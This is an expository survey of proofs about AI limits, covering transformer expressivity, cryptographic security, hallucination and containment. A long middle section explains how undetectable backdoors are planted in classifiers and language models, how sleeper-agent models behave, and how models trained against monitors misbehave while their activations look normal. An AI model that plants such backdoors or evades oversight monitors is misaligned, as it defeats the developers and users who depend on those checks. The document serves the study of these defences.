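| Experiment | Correct "hard" predictions | Correct "easy" predictions | Tasks that proved hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 34 of 40 | 47 of 83 | 11 of 19 |
| Longer inputs | 27 of 34 | 33 of 68 | 10 of 16 |
| Language models | 38 of 40 | 11 of 69 | 15 of 17 |

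Part of the difference arises because most tasks proved hard, which favors "hard" predictions. The rest arises because an "easy" prediction doesn't establish that a trained transformer will succeed. It usually rests on weights that someone constructed by hand, which training may never find. For TC0, it means only that the theorem doesn't rule out the task. Any single obstacle can make a transformer fail, including one that the theory leaves out.

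A correct prediction that a task is hard may have the wrong explanation. Results based on star-free, AC0 and C-RASP all predict that parity is hard because their simplified transformers can't express it, and the small transformers did fail. But they failed even on eight-bit strings. Given 65,536 training examples, they got only 49.7% to 59.1% of a sample of those same examples right. A small network can easily store the answers for all 256 eight-bit strings, so the obstacle was training, not expressivity.

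Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity theory comes closest to the real reason. Flipping any input bit changes the parity, but it can change the majority only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. In 2024 Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed that when a function is this sensitive to its input, small changes to the weights that compute it also disrupt the result, so good solutions are isolated and hard for gradient descent to find. This fits the weak gradient signal that theorists had found for parity in other networks, though at eight bits the training settings probably mattered too.

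Several other failures also came from training. The small transformers couldn't learn to tell whether a given link appeared in a list of links when trained on only the final answer. They learned it when the query came before the list and the training data also included a label for every link. Accuracy on binary addition kept rising with more data and varied widely between random initializations.

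Pretrained language models had different strengths and weaknesses from the small transformers. They could find a link in a list, but with reasoning off they failed on long inputs at majority, a task the small transformers had learned. None of the seven theories takes account of pretraining data or how a model splits text into tokens.

### State tracking and reasoning in large language models

The results changed a great deal when Altabaa and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same prompts with medium reasoning. It solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity, but still failed at brackets, binary addition, and one lookup task with three positions. It probably failed at brackets because the answer format required it to list every legal next symbol after each bracket. GPT-5 also solved both tasks that involve finding a path through a network. All six theories that cover these tasks classify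 them as hard, but the theories apply only to a single pass through the model, so this result doesn't contradict them.

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested older models on simple stories. In one task, three people stand in a line, pairs of them swap places, and the model says whether one person is now to the left or right of another. Guessing is right about 50% of the time, and each figure below comes from 50 stories.

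| Model | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 54% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 97% | 85% | 56% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 82% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B, chain of thought | 96% | 86% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chain of thought helped Llama 3 70B, as the theory suggests, but the TC0 limit can't explain why the model failed without it. Tracking three people through any number of swaps is in TC0, and following two swaps takes very little computation. GPT-4o, which is also a single-pass transformer when it answers directly, followed all ten swaps without a chain of thought. The weaker models had most likely not learned to track swaps.

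*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, which tests models on much longer sequences. Each problem is a list of variable assignments, as in a computer program, and the problems come in four levels of difficulty. If TC0 and NC1 differ, each level corresponds to a different set of transformer variants or circuits.

| Level | Example | Where the theory places it |
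|---|---|---|
| Constant | x is 4 and never changes | within reach of softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits |
| Overwriting | x becomes 7, whatever it was | in AC0 |
| Updating | x becomes x + 5, wrapping around at a maximum | in TC0 |
| Swapping | x and y trade values | in NC1 but not TC0 |

Transformers with 275 million weights, trained on lists of 8 to 256 assignments, fully learned every level except swapping at those lengths, which fits the theory. But they did worse at the other three levels on longer lists. Transformers without positional encodings began to fail just beyond the training lengths, while those with rotary encodings, a common type, began to fail at about ten times those lengths. Models with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from token to token, kept perfect accuracy at the first three levels on lists of up to 64,000 assignments.

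The benchmark also covers the frontier models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All did well with constants and overwriting. With updating and swapping, their accuracy fell as the lists grew and reached chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Sensitivity describes this pattern better than circuit depth does, because the models failed at both levels where the answer is highly sensitive to every earlier step. If the TC0 limit were the cause, they should have succeeded at updating and failed only at swapping.

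These models can reason in writing, which in theory makes all four levels solvable at any length, but they must write out every step correctly. At an average of one error per 10,000 steps, a model has about a 37% chance of finishing 10,000 steps without a mistake. Overwriting a variable erases any earlier error in it, whereas a sum or a swap carries the error forward to the end, which is probably one reason updating and swapping were so much harder.

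## Undetectable backdoors and the cryptographic proofs behind them, 2022 to 2026

Cryptographers have proved limits on what anyone can find out about a model by testing it or reading its weights, whereas the theorems about transformers limit what a model can compute. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. In 2022, four cryptographers showed how a dishonest developer could plant one that no efficient test would find. Like most proofs in cryptography, theirs are asymptotic and depend on unproved conjectures. Cryptographers have spent decades working out how much security such proofs guarantee at the key sizes used in practice.

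### The knapsack cipher

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key ciphers. It relied on the subset-sum or "knapsack" problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The public key is the list. To encrypt a message, the sender writes it in binary, adds up the numbers that correspond to the 1s, and sends the total, so an eavesdropper seems to face an NP-hard problem.

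Some lists are easy, though, such as 2, 3, 7, 15, where each number is larger than the sum of those before it. A total of 24 must include 15, because the other numbers add up to only 12. That leaves 9, which must include 7, and then 2. The receiver disguises an easy list like this by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 31, which gives the public key 3, 20, 26, 7. The message 1011 encrypts to 3 + 26 + 7 = 36. To decrypt it, the receiver multiplies 36 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and again keeps the remainder after division by 31. The result is 24, from which the receiver reads off the message using the easy list.

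Adi Shamir broke the Merkle-Hellman knapsack cipher in 1982 with a polynomial-time attack. The attack finds a multiplier and a modulus that turn the public list of numbers back into an easy one. Such a pair always exists because the receiver made the public list from an easy list, so the attack doesn't need to solve the knapsack problem in general. The NP-hardness proof was correct, but it concerned the hardest lists, which the cipher never used.

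### Concrete security and loose reductions

Cryptographers now usually prove that anyone who can break a cipher with randomly generated keys can also solve some problem believed to be hard. Such a proof covers the keys people use in practice. But in its asymptotic form, it shows only that no polynomial-time attacker succeeds with more than a negligible probability, one that eventually falls below 1/n^c for every c as the key length n grows, so an engineer can't use it to choose a key length.

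In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and colleagues developed concrete security, which quantifies both sides of the reduction. A concrete theorem gives the attacker's running time, the number of signatures or other responses it requests, its probability of success, and how much of that probability the reduction loses. A reduction that loses little is called tight.

In 1996 Bellare and Rogaway analyzed a signature scheme in which the signer scrambles a message with a hash function and then applies the secret RSA operation. They proved that a forger who computes q hashes can be turned into an attack on RSA that is about q times less likely to succeed. Suppose breaking RSA takes 2^112 steps, the usual estimate for 2,048-bit keys. A forger who runs for t steps can compute at most t hashes, so the proof guarantees only that t² is at least 2^112, which means that forging takes at least 2^56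 steps. A thousand computers, each performing a billion steps a second, could do that many in less than a day. Nobody knows how to forge signatures that fast, so the weakness is probably in the proof, not the scheme. Bellare and Rogaway also designed another scheme with a nearly tight proof.

Lattice cryptography has a much looser reduction. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that solving random instances of learning with errors (LWE) is at least as hard, for a quantum computer, as solving the worst cases of certain lattice problems. This seems to provide the assurance that the knapsack cipher lacked, but in 2016 Sanjit Chatterjee, Neal Koblitz, Alfred Menezes and Palash Sarkar calculated that the reduction loses a factor of around 2^500 in dimension 1,024, a realistic size.

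The best known methods for the lattice problem in that dimension take about 2^300 steps. If someone could solve LWE in a single step, Regev's reduction would turn that solution into a lattice algorithm that takes around 2^500 steps, which is slower than the known methods. A complete break of LWE at this size would therefore not contradict anything cryptographers believe about lattices, so the theorem gives no useful concrete bound. It is still some evidence that LWE has no built-in weakness like that of the knapsack cipher.

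### Key lengths and the best known attacks

Engineers therefore estimate how much computation the best known attack requires and choose a key long enough to make that attack infeasible. The official security analysis of Kyber, now the ML-KEM standard, starts from the observation that the best known attacks do not exploit the special structure of its lattices, as quoted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026).

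The best known classical attack on RSA is a factoring method called the number field sieve. Ignoring lower-order terms, its running time for a number N grows like e raised to the power 1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number, in September 2026. By the formula, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times harder. An asymptotic formula calibrated against a real computation can give a useful forecast until someone finds a better algorithm.

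In November 2026 AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make 1,024-bit RSA easier to attack. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that one makes it easier to forge signatures and the other to factor keys, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that a single forgery takes four billion queries and that computing costs fell 3.5-fold. That saving matters for 1,024-bit keys because they are already close to being breakable, but it makes little difference for 2,048-bit keys, which are about a billion times harder to factor.

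Two other attacks that AI found in 2026 show how little an attack's growth rate can reveal about its danger. The first is on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that isn't in use. Anthropic describes the attack, which a researcher developed with its model Mythos Preview, as halving the scheme's effective key size. The Hacker News (2026) gives the estimated costs:

| Version of HAWK | Cost before | Cost after |
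|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

(The figures for HAWK-256 are in units of work, and the others are in logic gates.) The attack still takes exponential time, but it reduces the work needed to break the smallest version by a factor of tens of millions.

The second is Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each structured component of the lattice and the number of components is fixed. ML-KEM uses n = 256. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 steps, an alarmingly small number. But *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, estimates that attacking even the smallest version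 would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The true exponent is therefore more than 15 times log₂ n.

ML-KEM also keeps n at 256 and adds components to reach higher security levels, whereas the algorithm's advantage appears as n grows. CIRG still expects the attack to improve and recommends the highest security level each application can support. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to replace keys is the greater risk.

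### Planting a backdoor that no efficient test can find

Cryptography is well suited to studying backdoors because someone chooses the bad input on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but it also wants to know whether the company can get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

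The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares it with an honest training algorithm. The backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first produces a classifier and a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input very slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its classifiers from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. In the black-box version, the test can only submit inputs and see the answers, while in the white-box version it also gets the weights.

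The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to a finished classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and if the signature is valid, it changes the classifier's answer.

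For example, a common type of signature has 512 bits, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The trainer can write a signature of the rest of the image into the lowest bits of 512 of those numbers, which changes each one by at most one brightness level. The chance that an ordinary image contains a valid signature by accident is less than one in 10^70, so the classifier is just as accurate as before. Even someone who has the weights would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. Seeing examples of such images doesn't help anyone make new ones.

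But an inspector who understood the weights could see that the network contains a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction that has white-box undetectability but works only for much simpler networks.

These networks have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. An honest trainer draws g from a normal distribution. The dishonest trainer picks a secret list s and draws each g so that g·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then moves every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum of the cosines therefore changes sign too, which flips the classification.

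To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to notice that the weights line up with an unknown direction s. This problem is a continuous version of LWE, and Goldwasser and colleagues base its hardness on that of worst-case lattice problems. The proof holds even if the inspector has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer claims to have used. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on a different conjecture.

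| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | any classifier | one hidden layer with random, untrained weights |
| What the trainer must control | the finished network | only the random numbers used in training |
| What an efficient inspector can't do | find an input that sets it off | tell whether the network has a backdoor, even with the weights |
| After seeing one triggered input and its original | still can't trigger it on other inputs | can trigger it on any input, by finding s |
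| Unproved assumption | one-way functions exist | worst-case lattice problems are hard |

(A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.)

To plant the random-feature backdoor, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in generating random numbers. A client could prevent this by supplying the random numbers and requiring a proof that the trainer used them. This defense doesn't help a client who depends on the trainer's expertise and so can't specify the algorithm in advance.

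A client might also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight doesn't affect its output, so the gradient is zero. Random noise is more promising, since changing the lowest bits of an image at random destroys a signature stored there. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes to the input or encode the signature so that it survives errors.

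Both proofs are asymptotic, so neither establishes how large a network must be before its backdoor is safe from detection. This hardly matters for the signature backdoor, because cryptographers have studied the concrete security of standard signatures for decades. For the random-feature backdoor, the reduction from worst-case lattice problems gives no practical guidance on the dimension, so a trainer would have to choose it based on the best known attacks. Anthropic's quantum algorithm doesn't threaten this backdoor, because the algorithm exploits a structure that general lattices lack.

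Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers cannot be detected efficiently. This result is narrower than their stated conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." Similarly, a proof that SAT is NP-hard does not show that the formulas used in industry are hard to solve. Other cryptographers have since proved, under similar assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter on inputs or outputs can block every harmful use.

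### Whether training can produce such a backdoor

The signature construction also works in language models, at least for someone who can edit the weights. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights to create a backdoor that even a defender with full access to the model can't feasibly activate without knowing the trigger. A company that downloads a model from an untrusted source therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing, however many prompts it tries.

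Most backdoor research, however, concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker can only add examples to the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that poisoning can't give the attacker a cryptographic advantage. Suppose an attacker uses a secret rule to decide which inputs are triggers and labels training examples accordingly. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, the training process has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

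Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 integers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under the first rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the second, the attacker multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights and added the results modulo 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the total was at least 512. Attacker and defender trained the same base model with equal numbers of labeled examples, including 10,000 triggers.

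| Secret rule | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists | Attacker's model, training lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Weighted sum of all 16 | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The attacker's models memorized most of the labels under the second rule but learned nothing that applied to new lists. That rule is closely related to LWE. With only 16 numbers, it isn't secure against a cryptographer, but gradient descent fails on it for the same reason it fails on parity. Three published types of attack, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of words, gave the same result. The attackers' accuracy was 79% to 90%, and the defenders' was 80% to 88%.

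This is a theorem about learnability, whereas the signature construction shows only that suitable weights exist. It suggests that if gradient descent learns a backdoor from examples, the backdoor's rule will be simple enough for a defender to learn too. But the defender needs examples of triggers and may not have any. Kaneko also tried getting them from Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model's weights for likely triggers. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when given correct labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

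The theorem also doesn't cover a model that develops its own trigger. Paul Christiano has suggested the example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. To check for them, the model would only need to recognize RSA-2048 and multiply two numbers, which it could have learned to do from ordinary text. Nobody can currently factor RSA-2048, so no test would set off the behavior. Someone who could read the model's weights well enough might still find the check, since nothing in this example hides it.

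Triggers that could more plausibly arise by accident may also be easier to remove. In 2024 Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training was effective at removing this behavior, but less so with simpler triggers such as a fixed phrase.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender may only need to recognize a backdoor's trigger when it arrives and refuse to act on it, rather than find the backdoor in advance. The Alignment Research Center studied this problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), partly as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training but badly when it detects an opportunity.

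Backdoor detection can be modeled as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function f, such as a classifier, and a distribution of inputs. The trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class that differs from f at x* and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives a full description of either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases indistinguishable.

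With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − VC · ε, up to a constant factor on the second term, where VC is the VC dimension of the class. To achieve this, the defender relearns the function by labeling a random sample of inputs with the function it received and training a new predictor on them. It then runs the new predictor on the suspicious input. If the backdoor is rare enough, the sample almost certainly misses it, so the new predictor gives the original answer. If the received function gives a different answer, that is a sign of a backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

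If a backdoor changes the answer of the image classifier whose VC dimension came out at about 340 million, but only on one input in a trillion, a sample of ten billion inputs has about a 1% chance of including a changed one. The best predictor trained on that sample is wrong at most 3.4% of the time. The defender has the advantage on these numbers, but each check requires training on ten billion examples, and nobody can run the predictor in the proof efficiently for neural networks.

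Christiano and colleagues proved that when defenders are limited to polynomial time, any efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. They also proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size circuits isn't efficiently defendable. The second proof uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell it from another scrambled program that computes the same function. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, which makes the result relevant to AI, but the proof's setup differs from how developers train models. The attacker in the game also chooses the original function, which in the proof is itself an obfuscated program with random-looking outputs.

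Defending is easier than learning for some classes that fall between these two results. One example is decision trees, which reach an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits. Suppose that a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and the inputs are uniformly random. An input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching an endpoint more than 20 questions deep. Suppose also that an attacker changes the tree's answer on a randomly chosen trigger input, while changing it on at most one input in 2^60 overall. If the trigger ended within 20 questions in the original tree, it must take at least 40 in the new one, because a shorter path would have changed the answer for more inputs than that limit allows. The defender only has to run the tree once and flag any input that takes unusually many questions.

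This defense uses the structure of the function instead of relearning it, which is also the aim of the Center's matching sampling principle. No one has found an equally reliable sign of a backdoor in a large neural network.

### How often detectors find planted backdoors

In experiments on language models, defenders have had much more success when they can examine prompts that contain the trigger. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then wrote hostile messages or insecure code. The backdoors survived standard safety training. But three months later another Anthropic team found that a simple linear test of the models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the test gave the triggered prompt the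 higher score more than 99% of the time. The team didn't need to know the trigger to build the test, because they compared the model's activity on generic question-and-answer pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was doing something dangerous. They warned that the signal might result from how researchers had planted the backdoors.

A detector with high accuracy in such tests may still not be accurate enough for practical use. If it catches 99% of triggers with a false alarm rate of 1%, and one prompt in a million contains a trigger, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it catches.

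Finding an unknown trigger is much harder. In a 2023 competition, contestants received a language model and a list of harmful outputs, and had to recover the phrases that the organizers had trained the model to respond to with those outputs. Narek Maloyan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted phrases, no better than sampling similar sentences at random. Contestants easily found other phrases that produced the same outputs. The organizers had planted the triggers with ordinary training and no cryptography. Low detection rates, though expected for an undetectable backdoor, therefore aren't evidence that a backdoor is cryptographically hidden, since the search methods may be poor.

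An attacker who knows the detector can also train against it. In December 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that models could misbehave while their internal activity looked normal to several kinds of monitor. In one experiment, the share of harmful requests that a monitor caught often fell from 100% to zero, while 90% of the attacks still succeeded. Hiding the activity made the model worse at a harder task, writing database queries. No cryptographic theorem predicts this loss in performance, because the signature construction leaves the original classifier intact.

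In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a backdoor scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behavior. Poisoned models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and checks which fragments cause unusual attention patterns and outputs. It found most of the backdoored models that the researchers had trained to give a fixed response, but it is less suited to backdoors whose output varies, such as one that inserts different security flaws into different programs. It also relies on memorized poisoned examples, which a model doesn't have if its backdoor was written directly into the weights.

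## Proofs that AI cannot do something, 2021 to 2026

Some theorists have presented proofs as limits on AI in general, not just on one architecture or training method. They have argued that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning, stop language models from making things up, or check that an AI is safe. Most of the theorems are correct, but whether they matter to a developer usually depends on their quantifiers, the words "for every" and "there is". A developer learns little about how a model will do on ordinary inputs from a proof that for every model there is some input it gets wrong.

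### Learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method and draw error-free examples from a distribution D of situations paired with human behavior. The engineer needs a program of limited length that does only slightly better than chance. In each situation, it must choose something a person might do a little more often than a random choice among all possible behaviors would. "A little" means by at least 1/n^d for some fixed d, where n is the size of the situation's description. They call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable.

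The proof is a reduction from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved NP-hard in 2022. Given a source of inputs labeled 0 or 1, we must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. We are promised that one of these is true. With a fast method for AI-by-Learning, we could treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behavior, run the method, and test the resulting program on new examples. If it did noticeably better than guessing, the perfect program would have to exist.

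*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* concludes that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". It argues that its hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under ideal conditions, so real engineers must face a problem at least as hard. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported van Rooij's view that creating AI with human-level cognition is "impossible".

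Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that D changes meaning partway through the argument. D is the distribution of human behavior in the informal account, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program could sample from. The theorem therefore shows that every efficient learning method fails on some distribution. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, such as decryption when the learner lacks the key. A model trained on human text doesn't have to learn all of them.

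The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behavior" with "the labels in ImageNet", so the same reasoning would show that networks can't learn to classify ImageNet photographs, even though they have been doing this since 2012. As Guerzhoy notes, the reasoning would even show that no method can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

People can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, so data about human behavior could contain unlearnable functions. This does not clearly repair the proof, because people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the training data include the written steps, the function may become much easier to learn, as parity does. If the data leave out a secret key, failure to predict the encrypted messages is unsurprising and has little to do with human-like intelligence.

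Guerzhoy shows that the theorem leaves open whether human behavior is learnable. Nothing in the theorem distinguishes human behavior from tasks that networks have already learned.

### Finding mathematical proofs

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that open questions in mathematics will remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people. They treat proof discovery as the problem of deciding whether a statement follows from the axioms. Results from the 1930s imply that no algorithm can decide this for every statement of ordinary mathematics.

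Some smaller parts of mathematics have an algorithm that decides whether any given statement is true, but it can be extremely slow. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, any such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of each sufficiently large length n, where c is a positive constant. If c were 0.01 and 1,000 symbols were long enough, some statement of that length would take more than about 10^308 steps. Dean and Naibo conclude that AI won't make proof discovery substantially easier.

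Dean and Naibo examine three open questions that computers had already settled. In 2016, researchers settled one of them by using a SAT solver to prove that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are colored red or blue, some three of the same color satisfy a² + b² = c². The final formula had 3,745 variables, so there were about 10^1127 possible assignments, but the solver ruled them all out in a little over four years of processor time.

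Dean and Naibo classify all three as brute-force searches applied to questions that a single finite object could settle. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is by contrast equivalent to the claim that every whole number has a certain checkable property, so a single number could refute it but not prove it. Dean and Naibo allow that automated methods might one day resolve a famous problem like this, but think that point "may still be a long way off".

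On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified it the next day after several independent checks. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Aaronson relates that AI had also proved the Unique Games Conjecture that October.

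The theorems that Dean and Naibo cite still hold. They rule out a single algorithm that decides every statement, and Claude didn't find one. Mathematicians usually work on one statement at a time, and computational complexity isn't a useful measure for a single yes-or-no question. A program that prints "true" gives the right answer about the Riemann hypothesis in one step, but nobody knew until November that it was the right program.

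Undecidability also doesn't prevent anyone from finding a proof that exists, because a program that lists every possible proof in order of length will eventually reach it. The obstacle is time, since an alphabet of just 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of length 100. Claude can't have found a proof of millions of lines by blind search, so it must have used some of the structure that makes this problem easier than the worst case.

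Dean and Naibo anticipated this objection. They acknowledged that the questions mathematicians choose to study might be easier than arbitrary ones, and called for a theory of "natural case complexity". They also wrote that it would be highly relevant if automated techniques resolved a longstanding open question. By that standard, their argument is no longer a good reason to expect AI to fail on open questions, though this doesn't mean AI will solve any particular one.

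### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that no model can avoid hallucinating entirely. In their formal setting, each question has one correct answer, and any other output counts as a hallucination.

The proof lists all the models of some kind, such as those that run in polynomial time, and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 to be different from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to be different from both model 1's and model 2's answers, and so on. Model 50 is therefore wrong about question 50 and every later question.

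The theorem shows that for every such list of models, there is a set of correct answers on which each model makes at least one mistake. Developers don't face this problem, because the answers to real questions weren't chosen to contradict their models. Xu and colleagues argue that the real world is more complicated than their formal one, so real models must hallucinate too. They also give more natural examples, such as a model limited to polynomial time, which can't list all 2^n strings of n bits. But these results don't predict how often a model will be wrong about questions people ask. Their definition of hallucination also includes answering "I don't know", unless that is defined as the correct answer.

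*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, two of them also at OpenAI, gives a more useful account. For facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people, the share that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the share that a new question will ask about but the data never mentioned. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated and that the facts are random rather than chosen by an adversary who has seen the model. Developers do face these conditions, and they can test the prediction by counting the facts that appear once and the model's errors.

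Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable, since a model could answer only questions whose answers it finds in a database and otherwise say "I don't know". They blame its persistence partly on how benchmarks are graded. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 75%, an error loses three points, and a guess with a 75% chance of being right scores zero on average.

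OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column shows the score at a 50% threshold, where each error subtracts one point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score out of 100 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older model has slightly higher accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. Two models aren't enough to show that grading caused the difference, but they show that hallucination rates can fall substantially without any increase in knowledge. Efforts to reduce hallucination can therefore be worthwhile even if some hallucination is "inevitable".

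### Containing and verifying AI

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses the halting problem to argue that nobody can build a perfect safety check. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people. To find out whether a harmless program T stops, we could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this kind of argument to every nontrivial property of what programs compute.

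This result is about checking every program, but a developer needs an answer about only one system and can design that system to be easier to check. In 2009, for example, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification. Rice's theorem didn't rule this out, because they didn't need a method that works for every kernel. A checker can also answer "don't know", and a cautious developer would then run only the programs it approves.

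A time limit removes the undecidability. If a chatbot stops after at most 100,000 tokens and its inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many cases to check. There are still far too many to check one by one, but verifiers already face that difficulty, and developers also lack a formal definition of harm.

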